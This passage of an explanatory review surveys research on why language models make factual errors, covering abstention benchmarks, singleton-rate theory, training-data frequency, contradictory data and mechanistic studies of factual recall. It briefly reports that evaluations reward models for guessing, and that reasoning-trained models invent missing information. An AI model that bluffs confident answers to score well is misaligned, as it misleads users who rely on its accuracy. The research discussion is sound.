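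Accuracy also depends on how much a model reasons. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can choose how long it should be. When Kelly and colleagues reduced this setting from high to low on Gemini 4 Carbon, its score under the strict standard fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones. The prompts were the same, so many of the additional errors were due to the reduced reasoning.

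### Conditions that make errors more likely

The best-known pattern in factual errors is that models tend to make more of them about people, places and events that their training text seldom mentions, partly because they have fewer chances to learn those facts during pretraining. Kim and colleagues distinguish facts that are absent from the training data, such as recent news, from facts that are present but poorly learned.

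Models do not always get rare facts wrong. Monperrus (2026) tested 29 models on the biography of its author, a researcher at a Swedish university. Several models, including the GPT-5 family and Claude Sonnet 4.5, made no errors. They may have learned the biography, or they may have declined to supply details they lacked, but a single biography is weak evidence either way.

False premises also cause errors. *Overview*, another page of the digest on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model challenged false premises 80% of the time, more often than the models it was compared with. It presumably accepted at least some of the rest. Kelly and colleagues found that in 8% of wrong answers a model had accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle whose details had changed. People accept false premises too. When the researchers tried out a question about an event that never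 happened, three of the four people who answered it named a real treaty.

Sometimes a sensible question leaves out something the answer depends on. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks how much prednisone to give a dog when the vet prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The right dose depends on the dog's weight, which the question doesn't mention. A model should ask for the weight or explain how to calculate the dose, but it may just give a number.

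*AbstentionBench* contains more than 35,000 questions without a definite answer, drawn from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer or rest on a false premise. Others depend on personal opinion, on events after the model's training, or on missing details about the situation or what the user wants. In this test, a model errs if it gives a definite answer and abstains if it expresses doubt or points out the problem.

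The results varied greatly between datasets. Models almost always abstained on one set of questions whose answers nobody knows, but almost never on a set of medical questions with missing details. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. To test mathematical reasoning, Kirichenko and colleagues took ordinary problems and removed everything before the final question, including the numbers needed to solve it. Models given extra training in reasoning often invented the missing information. Across the benchmark, this training reduced abstention by 24% on average.

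The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The judge was also a small model that agreed with human labels only 88% of the time. But a more recent experiment, *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), suggests something similar. It gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with an option to abstain. In one condition the correct answer was among the options. In the other a wrong answer replaced it, so the models could avoid an error only by abstaining.

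Removing the correct answer raised abstention by an average of 5 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant for only two of the eight models. Abstention depended much more on the model than on whether a correct option was available. With the correct answer present, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, while ChatGPT Astra abstained 63% of the time.

All this counts against Scott Logic's claim that errors often have no condition that explains them. Someone could identify a false premise or a missing dose in the input before seeing the answer. Rarity is harder to identify because it does not show in the wording of the question. These conditions do not predict every error, though, and Scott Logic's best examples are errors that disappear when the wording changes in a way that shouldn't matter.

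### Errors that disappear when the wording changes

Kim and colleagues tested such cases in October 2026. They asked two fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, factual questions from the TriviaQA and SimpleQA datasets, with no documents to consult. They then repeated each question with several versions of the instructions, five settings for choosing tokens, and up to 30 paraphrases that kept the meaning and added no hints.

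An error counted as a "semantic illusion" if at least one of these attempts gave the right answer. The name comes from a trick question in psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know it was Noah's ark. If no attempt was right, the error went into a third category if the model expressed doubt at least once, and otherwise counted as persistent.

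The first row shows how the errors divided with ten paraphrases and instructions that asked only for an answer. The second row shows the results after the researchers added an instruction allowing the model to say it did not know.

| Instructions | Right under some wording or setting | Never right, no doubt expressed | Never right, some doubt expressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 36% | 2% |
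| "I don't know" also allowed | 64% | 4% | 32% |

Scott Logic is right that many errors go away after a trivial change, at least in these two models. But more than a third persisted through every change when the models weren't invited to express doubt. As the second row shows, a single added instruction got the models to express doubt on most of the questions that had produced those persistent errors.

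Kim and colleagues interpret a correct answer under at least one wording as a sign that the model has the relevant knowledge but does not apply it consistently. But a model with enough attempts will sometimes guess correctly. If it picked a birth month at random 30 times, it would have a 93% chance of being right at least once. Even when rewording a question did correct an error, only 17% of the paraphrases of a typical question gave the right answer in Gemma and 13% in Llama.

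However, guesswork probably doesn't explain all of these cases. Many of the questions ask for a name or something equally specific, and a random name would almost never be right. A model that produces the correct name in one attempt out of seven probably learned something about the answer, even if a wrong name usually has a higher probability.

The two kinds of error also responded differently to existing correction methods, which received only the original question, not the model's answers to the paraphrases. Among the errors they flagged, methods that estimate a model's uncertainty corrected about 30% of the ones that could disappear, but only 4% of the persistent ones. Methods that supplied outside information corrected about 20% of the persistent errors. This fits the idea that persistent errors often come from missing knowledge, though the low success rate leaves much unexplained.

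### What chance contributes

Sometimes an error disappears when the same prompt is run again, usually because the model chooses tokens randomly. In the earlier example about Australia's capital, a user who got "Sydney" the first time would have a 70% chance of getting "Canberra" on a second run.

Chance explains why one run gave "Sydney" and the next gave "Canberra", but the 26% probability of "Sydney" came from the prompt and the model's weights. With different training, it could have been 0.1%.

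The longer a reply is, the more opportunities there are for chance to affect the answer. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, Gemini 4 Neon generated an average of nearly 10,000 tokens of reasoning per prompt. One early choice can change the reasoning that follows, so a rerun may reach a different answer even if the model's final step is nearly certain given the reasoning before it.

The type of error often stays the same when the text changes. When Kim and colleagues varied the settings for choosing tokens, Llama produced exactly the same text only 34% of the time, but a question kept the same label 85% of the time. Whether an error was persistent or could disappear depended much more on the model and the question than on a particular random draw.

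Unlike a die, whose probabilities are the same on every roll, a language model computes new probabilities for every prompt. Rewording a question may therefore correct an error even when the program makes no random draw. An explanation of the model's accuracy and errors has to show why the right answer usually gets a higher probability than a wrong one, and why a wrong answer sometimes gets a high probability.

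## Why learning to predict text makes true statements likely

Training sets the probabilities that a model gives to right and wrong answers, so the text it learned from may partly explain its accuracy. That text doesn't label statements as true or false, though, so pretraining would raise the probability of "Sydney" as readily as "Canberra" if a document named Sydney as Australia's capital.

### The argument that truth plays no part in training

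Bouyamourn (2023), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure*, turns this worry into a theorem. A sentence is true if the state of the world it describes is the actual one. But a model's output depends only on its training corpus $C$ and the prompt $P$. If $V$ is a complete list of which states of the world are actual, then

$$\hat{f}(x \mid C, P, V) = \hat{f}(x \mid C, P)$$

where $\hat{f}$ is the probability that the model gives to a sentence $x$. Changing $V$ makes no difference. Joe Biden won the 2020 US presidential election, but with some corpus and some prompt the most probable sentence may be that Donald Trump won it.

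Bouyamourn considers the objection that the corpus contains information about the world, and argues that even a corpus of true sentences would not ensure true output. Language models produce sentences that appear nowhere in their training text, and a new sentence can resemble true ones without meaning the same as any of them. For example, "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is very similar to both "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the largest city in Australia". Bouyamourn proposes comparing each output with a body of evidence and discarding it unless it paraphrases something there.

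The theorem is correct, but it shows only that the most probable sentence can be false. That sentence could still be true 99% of the time. The equation also holds the corpus fixed while the facts change, but in reality the facts help determine the corpus. If Trump had won in 2020, four years of news reports would have described a different president, and a model trained on them would give a different answer. The model learns about the election only through those reports, but they are usually enough for it to answer correctly.

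A model's accuracy therefore depends on how closely its training text follows the facts and on how much it learns from that text. Assuming at first that the text is perfectly accurate makes the learning easier to study.

### Generating an answer and recognising a valid one

Kalai and colleagues proved in 2025 that a base model will produce errors even if its training text contains none, and that the number of errors depends on the kind of fact. A revised version of their work appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

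Their proof compares generating statements with a task that is in some sense easier, deciding whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are errors, drawn at random from all the plausible errors. Any language model can take this test. It counts as calling a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible errors. The theorem is

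$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid?") is the fraction of the test it gets wrong. $|V|$ is now the number of valid statements, so $|V|/|E|$ is small when invalid statements greatly outnumber valid ones.

The last term, $\delta$, measures calibration, the match between the model's probabilities and actual frequencies. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all statements it individually rates above $1/|E|$ and the combined frequency of those statements in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. If it were large, the model could lower its prediction penalty by scaling all those probabilities up or down together, so training would not yet have reached a minimum.

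The factor of 2 comes from the two ways of failing the test. If a model classifies a false statement as valid, it gives that statement a probability above $1/|E|$. The statement makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, so the model generates it at least twice as often as it appears there.

A model can also fail to recognise valid statements. Suppose the ones it misses make up 20% of the training distribution, and therefore 10% of the test. A calibrated model puts about 20% of its own probability on statements below the threshold. Very little of that 20% can go to valid statements, because there are few of them and each gets at most $1/|E|$. The rest goes to errors, so the model generates errors about 20% of the time, again twice its failure rate on the test.

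### Birthdays and facts seen once

Take a person whose birthday never appears in the training text. Ignoring leap years, one date is right and 364 are wrong. A model with no information might give each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. On the test it therefore rejects every date, including the right one. Right dates make up half of the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 50%. No date is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero, and the theorem gives

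$$\text{err} \ge 2 \times 0.5 - \frac{1}{364} - 0 \approx 99.7\%$$

This agrees with common sense, since a random guess at someone's birthday is wrong 364 times out of 365. A model could avoid the error by not answering, but a base model imitates documents, and a document that begins "She was born on" nearly always continues with a date.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many questions are like this using Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species that appear only once in her notes. Because species seen once indicate how many others she has not seen, Turing's method estimates a 20% chance that the next bird will belong to a species she has not recorded.

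Applied to training text, the *singleton rate* (sr) is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, $N$. Kalai and colleagues consider arbitrary facts, which no pattern in the other facts would help to predict. They prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $|E|$ is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question. Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. The singleton rate is 20%. The second term is 0.5% and the third is 1.5%, so a perfectly calibrated model would give a wrong date at least 18% of the time, if people asked about birthdays in the same proportions as the text mentions them.

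A model could memorise the dates for all 20 million people whose birthdays appeared once and still make errors when asked about people who were not in its training data.

The theorem also gives an upper bound. With the same numbers, there is an efficient way to train a calibrated model that errs at most 20.1% of the time. For nearly 80% of the questions, such a model either gives the right date or abstains, as in the training text.

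The theorem applies to base models. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could avoid hallucinations entirely by answering only from a calculator and a database and saying "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem allows this because such a program would be a badly calibrated predictor of text. They attribute much of the guessing that remains after post-training to tests that reward it.

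### Which facts a model is likely to get right

Most country capitals appear many times in training text, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the lower bound on errors falls to zero. Kalai and colleagues observe that language models rarely get capitals or Einstein's birthday wrong. The bound does not predict this success, because a lower bound of zero is compatible with any number of errors. The upper bound is more helpful, but it only proves that some training method would succeed, and developers may not be using that method.

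Learning a fact that appears often in the training text can lower a model's total prediction penalty far more than learning a rare one. Suppose the text names Australia's capital 10,000 times and gives a certain person's birthday once. If the model assigns a probability of one third to each of three cities, its penalty is about 1.1 each time the capital is named, so learning the capital can lower the total by about 11,000. Learning the birthday can lower it by at most 5.9, the penalty for a random guess among 365 dates. A model with limited capacity would therefore learn the capital first.

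Some errors have little to do with rare facts. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from only the previous two. Such a model cannot distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of", so if both are equally common, it will choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time, however much text it learns from. Kalai and colleagues describe a similar limitation in DeepSeek-V3, which receives tokens rather than letters. When they asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it repeatedly answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and found one D.

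At the other extreme, spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur throughout the text, so a good model can learn them well enough to spell correctly in sentences it has never seen.

### Tests of the effect of frequency

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how once-seen facts relate to errors by controlling how often facts were repeated. They first trained very simple models, which predict each word from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. Each statement listed an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose from almost zero to about 50%. The error rate could stay below the share of once-seen facts because the models also became less well calibrated.

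Miao and Kearns then trained four small transformers on invented biographies, and again found fewer false statements when fewer facts appeared only once. They also deliberately worsened calibration by repeating a small part of the training examples several times. In a small T5 model, doing this late in training cut false statements by about 40% without reducing accuracy on direct questions. In two GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased false statements, and early repetition reduced them by only 8% to 10%. Calibration therefore appears to affect how often models make false statements, but worsening it does not reliably reduce them.

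For most language models, nobody outside the developer can check what the training text contained. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, used nanochat, a family of small models whose pretraining text is public. They searched the 97 million documents in that text for answers to thousands of questions, and used another language model to discard documents that contained the right words by coincidence.

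On questions taken from Google searches, a nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters answered 19.6% correctly when a search of its training text had found the answer, and 0.8% when it had not. Among questions whose answer was found, accuracy was more than twice as high when the answer appeared in more than 50 documents as when it appeared in one to five. Questions with frequent answers may also be easier in other ways, so frequency may not explain the whole difference.

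The same model still failed on about four-fifths of the questions whose answers it had seen. The smallest models, with 561 million parameters, got fewer than 1% of them right by the same strict scoring, and how often they had seen an answer made no difference. A model therefore needs both training text that states a fact and enough parameters to store it.

Academic references are a difficult case for the singleton account. Publications tend to appear in many places, such as CVs, web pages and the reference lists of other papers, so Kalai and colleagues would expect few of them to be singletons. Yet language models are notorious for inventing references, which suggests that a neural network may be worse than a database at storing such details.

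Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured how much the size of the model and the popularity of the topic matter. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, some with millions of publications and some with fewer than 50, and scored each reference on details such as its title, authors and year. For 16 models of known size, they fitted the formula

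$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, $S$ is the number of publications on the topic, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. These two quantities explained 60% of the variation in quality, and between 74% and 94% within a single family of models. In the Llama family, ten times as many parameters raised quality by about 0.22. Across the families, ten times as many publications raised it by about 0.08.

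Smith and colleagues think this may happen because a model represents many concepts with the same vectors, so the concepts interfere with one another. A frequent concept would then have a stronger signal, and a larger model would have less interference. Their results fit this idea but do not establish it. The instructions also asked for a list with no commentary, so a model that could recall only four suitable papers had little opportunity to explain this.

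### Contradictory text

Training text contains mistakes. If 60% of documents named Canberra as Australia's capital and 40% named Sydney, a model that matched these frequencies would give Canberra a probability of 60%. Some research suggests that models can do better than this, favouring correct answers even when wrong ones are equally common.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested this with 5,000 mathematical problems, including arithmetic, factoring and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the text, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In another, the wrong solutions to each type of problem all followed the same false rule, so their errors were coherent. Krestnikov trained small transformers from scratch on each version.

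Researchers often measure a model's preference by comparing the probability of the correct solution with that of one wrong solution. This comparison exaggerates the preference if errors can take several forms. Suppose a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong but cannot predict which error will occur. It gives the correct solution 50% and divides the other 50% among the possible errors. Krestnikov's main experiment had an average of 12 possible errors.

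| | One possible error | Twelve possible errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct solution | 50% | 50% |
| Probability of each wrong solution | 50% | 4.2% |
| Correct solution's share against one wrong solution | 50% | 92.3% |
| Correct solution's share against all wrong solutions | 50% | 50% |

With twelve possible errors, the correct solution beats any single wrong one easily, even though the model gives correct solutions no more probability than their frequency in the text. Krestnikov therefore used the share against all the wrong solutions that the error generator could produce:

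$$s = \frac{c}{c + w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}$$

Here $s$ is the share, $c$ is the model's probability for the correct solution, and $w_1$ to $w_n$ are its probabilities for the $n$ possible wrong ones. A model that only reproduces frequencies scores exactly 50%, no matter how many forms the errors take. In the table of results below, "Pairwise wins" is the percentage of problems on which the correct solution had a higher average probability per token than the wrong solution in the text.

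| Parameters | Random errors: pairwise wins | Random errors: share | Coherent errors: share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

Models with 86 million parameters favoured correct solutions over random errors by 9 percentage points more than frequency alone would produce. On the pairwise measure, the excess was 37 points.

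Small models give some probability to solutions that never occurred in the text, so their low shares are not evidence that they preferred errors. When Krestnikov trained models on related problems with no errors, the correct solution's share was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million. On a second collection of problems, models preferred correct solutions even at 12 million parameters, and the preference reached 59.4% at 86 million.

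Models of any size showed no preference for correct solutions over coherent errors. They preferred the correct solution in slightly under 50% of comparisons because the wrong solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to be more probable. Among solutions of equal length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%. Models instead favored the more frequent kind of solution. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, models preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons, and when 80% did, they preferred it in 90%. These pairwise comparisons are fair because each false rule produces only one wrong solution per problem.

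One exception was a false rule that added a constant to the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the working correct. The correct solution had a 55.6% share against this rule at 86 million parameters, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference.

### Compression and predictability

Krestnikov originally explained the preference for correct solutions as a result of compression. Predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it, because text that a model considers probable can be stored in fewer bits. A model would have to memorise a separate mistake for every problem to predict random errors, but it could store a false rule once and use it everywhere. On this theory, a model should be less likely to learn a false rule the longer the rule takes to describe.

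Two experiments no longer seemed to confirm the theory once Krestnikov measured them against all possible errors. In the first, the number of false rules behind the wrong solutions varied. Going from one rule to two raised the correct solution's pairwise wins from 47% to 79%, but its share against all possible errors barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. In the second, a single false rule relied on a table of constants, so a longer table made the rule longer to describe. As the table grew from 1 constant to 64, the correct solution's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% against the one error in the text, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% against every error the table could produce.

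Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that these experiments had measured compression. Krestnikov still treats compression as the motivation for the research and a possible interpretation of it, but no longer as a demonstrated mechanism.

In a further experiment, Krestnikov varied how predictable the errors were. Each problem had about 17 possible wrong solutions, and Krestnikov always scored the correct one against all of them. Krestnikov selected the wrong solution at random in one text, and by the last digit of a number in the problem in another. A model could learn the second rule, which Krestnikov calls a learnable selector.

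| How the text selected the wrong solution | Share at 474 million parameters |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| By a formula that no model learned | 54.8% |
| By the sum of three last digits | 48.8% |
| By the sum of two last digits | 49.2% |
| By one last digit | 43.4% |

The contrast between random selection and one last digit persisted in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters. It suggests that models resist errors unless they can predict them. But the fall below 50% may mean only that the models were less confident in the correct solution, not that they had begun to favour the false system. The correct solution still had a share of 65.1% when compared only with the one wrong solution used in the text. The texts also contained different problems, which makes the comparison less exact.

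### Scattered mistakes and shared ones

These experiments used small models and artificial mathematics, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. Still, they suggest which mistakes a model is likely to pick up from its training text. If someone mistypes a date, few others will make the same error. A popular myth is more like a coherent false rule, because thousands of people state it the same way. Krestnikov links the results for coherent errors to TruthfulQA, a test on which models repeated common misconceptions.

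When probability is split among different errors, measurement is harder, but people who use the model benefit. If the model always picks the most probable answer, the right answer only has to be more probable than each wrong one, not all of them combined. Suppose 40% of documents give the right year for a battle and the other 60% are divided equally among six wrong years. The right year has a probability of 40% and each wrong year has 10%, so the model always gives the right year, even though most of the documents are wrong.

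Something like this may have happened when Krestnikov tested models with 86 million parameters that always chose the most probable token. Models trained on random errors solved 52.8% of the test problems, compared with 35.5% for those trained on coherent errors.

The accuracy that Scott Logic called accidental therefore has an explanation. People who know a fact tend to agree about it, while people who are mistaken often disagree, so a system that learns which answers are common tends to learn the true ones. This doesn't help when nearly everyone makes the same mistake, or when the text barely mentions the subject.

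### Internal models of games, space and time

A system could in principle exploit these frequencies by storing and counting sentences, without representing anything the sentences describe. Scott Logic and others deny that language models represent the world, but there is evidence that training on sequences can produce at least some representations of it.

The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a transformer that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on sequences of moves from the board game Othello. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that the training data did not include the rules or the board. Researchers could still use probes to read the position of the pieces from the model's activations. When they edited the activations to represent a different position, the model predicted moves that were legal in the edited position and not in the real one. Later work found that the representation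 is simplest when it marks each piece as "mine" or "yours" rather than black or white.

The editing experiment shows that the model uses its representation of the board to choose a move. A system that tracks the board could also find legal moves in positions that its training games never reached, which it could not do by repeating stored sequences. But Othello is a small world with fixed rules. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) cautions that success there does not guarantee that a model can track the real world, which is open-ended and noisy.

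Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for representations of the real world in Llama-2, a family of base models from Meta. They gave the models names of places, people and events, recorded the activations at the end of each name, and trained linear probes on these activations to predict latitude and longitude or a date. The probes also worked well on names left out of their training, so the information must have come from the models' pretraining. This is weaker evidence than the editing experiment on Othello, because the models may not use the information that the probes extract.

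Researchers also usually cannot identify which patterns in the training data produce such representations, because the tasks are too complex, as *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) notes. Even when a model forms a representation, it may not be able to use it freely. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), models read a prompt that traced a random walk over a hidden grid of words. Their activations came to reflect the grid's layout, but the models struggled to use that layout when a new task depended on it.

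## How a model recalls a fact, and how the same process yields false answers

The statistics of training text help explain why a true answer is often the most probable one, but a trained model has only its weights and the prompt when it answers. Researchers have traced how models use these to recall simple facts, mostly in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The process they found accounts for many correct answers but can also produce false ones.

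### Finding where a fact enters the computation

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied facts that consist of a subject, a relation and an object. In "The Space Needle is in downtown Seattle", the subject is the Space Needle, and the model has to supply the object, Seattle. They ran GPT-2 XL, an early model with 48 layers, three times on each of 1,000 statements:

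1. In the clean run, the model processed the prompt normally, and the researchers saved its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually made the model lose the answer.
3. In the restored run, they added the same noise but put back one saved activation, at one position and one layer.

If restoring a single activation brings "Seattle" back, that activation must carry information the answer depends on. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer-15 activation at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only an MLP layer's output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

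Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject as soon as the model has processed its name, several words before it has to answer. They tested this by editing the weights. Part of an MLP layer is a matrix $W$ that turns a vector $k$, which here represents the subject, into a vector $v$ that the layer adds to the residual stream. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they looked for a vector $v_*$ that would make "Paris" the likely answer. They then replaced $W$ with a matrix $\hat{W}$ that satisfies

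$$\hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

while changing the output for other subjects as little as possible. On 10,000 facts from a standard test, the model gave the required answer 99.8% of the time after such an edit, and 22.2% of the time without one.

Editing one layer is enough to change a fact that a model recalls, but this does not prove that the layer stored the fact. In 2023 Hase and colleagues showed that researchers can also change a fact by editing layers that tracing does not identify.

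### From the subject to the answer

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) investigated that puzzle by studying how information moves through GPT-2 XL and the larger GPT-J. They gave each model about 1,200 prompts that it already completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple). They describe recall in three steps.

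First, early MLP layers add information about the subject to the vector at the last token of its name. Geva and colleagues scored every vocabulary token against this vector at each layer and looked at the 50 with the highest scores. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "armor". The share of the top 50 that also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject rose through the layers to nearly half. This share fell by about 88% when they removed the output of ten early MLP layers at that position, and by less than 30% when they removed the output of attention layers instead.

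Some of the information in the enriched vector is false of the subject. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top tokens from GPT-2's middle-layer vector included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Converting a middle layer's vector into tokens is approximate, so the list may not exactly match what the model uses. Still, it suggests that enrichment adds whatever training has linked to a name, including some errors.

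Second, information about the relation moves to the last position in the prompt. Geva and colleagues found this by blocking attention from the last position to chosen words, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the words outside the subject, such as "is owned by", reduced the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%, while blocking attention to the subject reduced it by up to 60%, in later layers. The last position therefore receives information about the relation before most of the information about the subject.

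Third, attention heads in the upper layers extract the requested attribute from the subject's vector. In 68.2% of the prompts given to GPT-2, at least one attention layer added a vector whose top token was the final answer, and at least one MLP layer did so in 31.3%. Just before extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the tokens in the subject's vector, so the heads were not just copying the top-ranked token. When the researchers gave the heads the subject's vector from an early layer, before enrichment, extraction became up to 50% less frequent.

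On this account, when a model processes "The capital of Australia is", early layers would add "Canberra", "Sydney" and many other associations to the representation at "Australia". Attention heads at "is" would then pick out "Canberra" because the earlier words indicate that the answer is a capital.

### Refinements and exceptions

Later studies support the main outline but differ on what each component does. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) examined questions with several correct answers, where a model must also avoid repeating itself. MLPs mattered most in early layers at the subject and in late layers at the last position, and attention peaked in between. The last MLPs may therefore help promote an answer after attention has brought information about the subject to the last position. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) found that blocking attention to the subject and relation did the most damage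 in layers 10 to 20, and that the pattern was very similar for English and other languages.

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared how 17 models recall facts. GPT and LLaMA models relied on early MLP layers, as in the earlier work, but the earliest attention layers contributed more in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen.

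Choe and colleagues' tests did not all give the same result. In the Qwen-based models, restoring the output of early attention layers recovered much of the lost answer, but cutting those layers off hardly reduced the effect. They decided that the second test had not suppressed attention properly, and replaced it with one that set the layers' output to zero. The new result was consistent with that of the first test. Their work is a good enough reason not to assume that every model stores facts in the same place, but the evidence for where Qwen stores them is weaker.

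Some facts change over time. Cristiano Ronaldo played for Real Madrid in 2010 and Juventus in 2020, so a model may have learned both clubs and must choose between them. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) studied this choice in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for".

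The researchers found that the year affects the answer by two routes. In the first, the subject's tokens attend to the year, so the vector at "Ronaldo" already favours the right club. When the researchers patched this vector from a 2010 prompt into a 2020 prompt, the score for the 2010 club rose, the score for the 2020 club fell, and the scores for clubs from other years changed little. In the second, the last position attends to the year directly, and MLP layers near the end of the model use that information to favour one club. Transferring only this information recovered 37% to 49% of the difference between the two prompts, but almost none of it when the researchers kept the MLP layers from responding.

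The two effects are roughly additive, and both contribute on most prompts, in proportions that depend on the question. The route through the subject accounted for 64% to 75% of the combined effect on questions about which office someone held, and 20% to 46% on questions whose answer was a sports team.

Niwa and colleagues therefore describe recall as a selection among competing facts. If they are right, a model that has learned the correct fact could still give a false answer by selecting the wrong one. Their experiments cannot show whether this happens because they kept only prompts that the models answered correctly, as Geva and colleagues had done.

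### How recall forms in training

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied how recall develops in a small transformer with eight layers and 44 million parameters. They trained it on biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and home city. No fact could be worked out from another, so the model had to learn each one separately. The researchers tested it on sentences with new wording to rule out word-for-word memorisation.

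The model learned in three phases. It first learned general frequencies, such as how common each birthplace was. It then stopped improving for a long time and could do no better than guess from these frequencies. It learned facts about individuals only in the third phase. The length of the middle phase grew almost in proportion to the number of people the model had to learn about.

Performance was flat in that middle phase, but the attention heads increasingly attended to the person's name when the model had to predict a fact about that person. Zucchet and colleagues think this had to happen before the model could learn facts efficiently. Training corrects errors by passing a signal back through the connections that produced a prediction. Until attention connects the prediction of a fact, such as a birthplace, to the name, little of that signal reaches the part of the model that processes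 the name.

To test this explanation, researchers saved one model's attention patterns at different stages of training, then made a new model use them from the start of its training. With patterns from the end of the flat phase, the new model skipped that phase entirely.

As the model learned facts about individuals, it also began to give wrong answers about people it had never encountered. It predicted particular wrong birthplaces and employers for them with too much confidence, though with less than it had about people in its training data. A well-calibrated model would instead have relied on how common each birthplace or employer was overall. Learning to connect names with facts therefore produced both the correct answers and the overconfident errors.

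Adding new facts later was difficult. When the researchers trained the model on new people, its performance on the original ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The attention patterns hardly changed, and a tiny network with a single MLP and no attention behaved in much the same way, so the new training probably damaged associations stored in the MLP layers. Mixing in some of the original biographies reduced the forgetting but did not prevent the initial collapse.

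Whether a model can use a fact also depends on how the training text presents it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies, then on questions about some of the people, and tested them with questions about the others. Models did better on the test when each biography appeared in several wordings, or when full names replaced pronouns. Shuffling the sentences also improved results when there were several wordings, but worsened them when there was only one.

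One part of *Physics of Language Models* (2023) reports that models answered only 9.7% of questions correctly after training on a single version of each biography, but over 96.6% after training on five wordings with shuffled sentences. Varied wording seems to teach a model to connect a fact with the person rather than with a particular sequence of words.

This may partly explain why the nanochat models that Gu and colleagues tested failed on most questions whose answers were in their training text. It also suggests that frequent facts have another advantage, because a fact that appears in thousands of documents usually appears in many different wordings.

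### False answers that come from recall

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) applied the three-step account to false answers. They argue that a model's activations mostly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, and only weakly reflect whether the answer is true.

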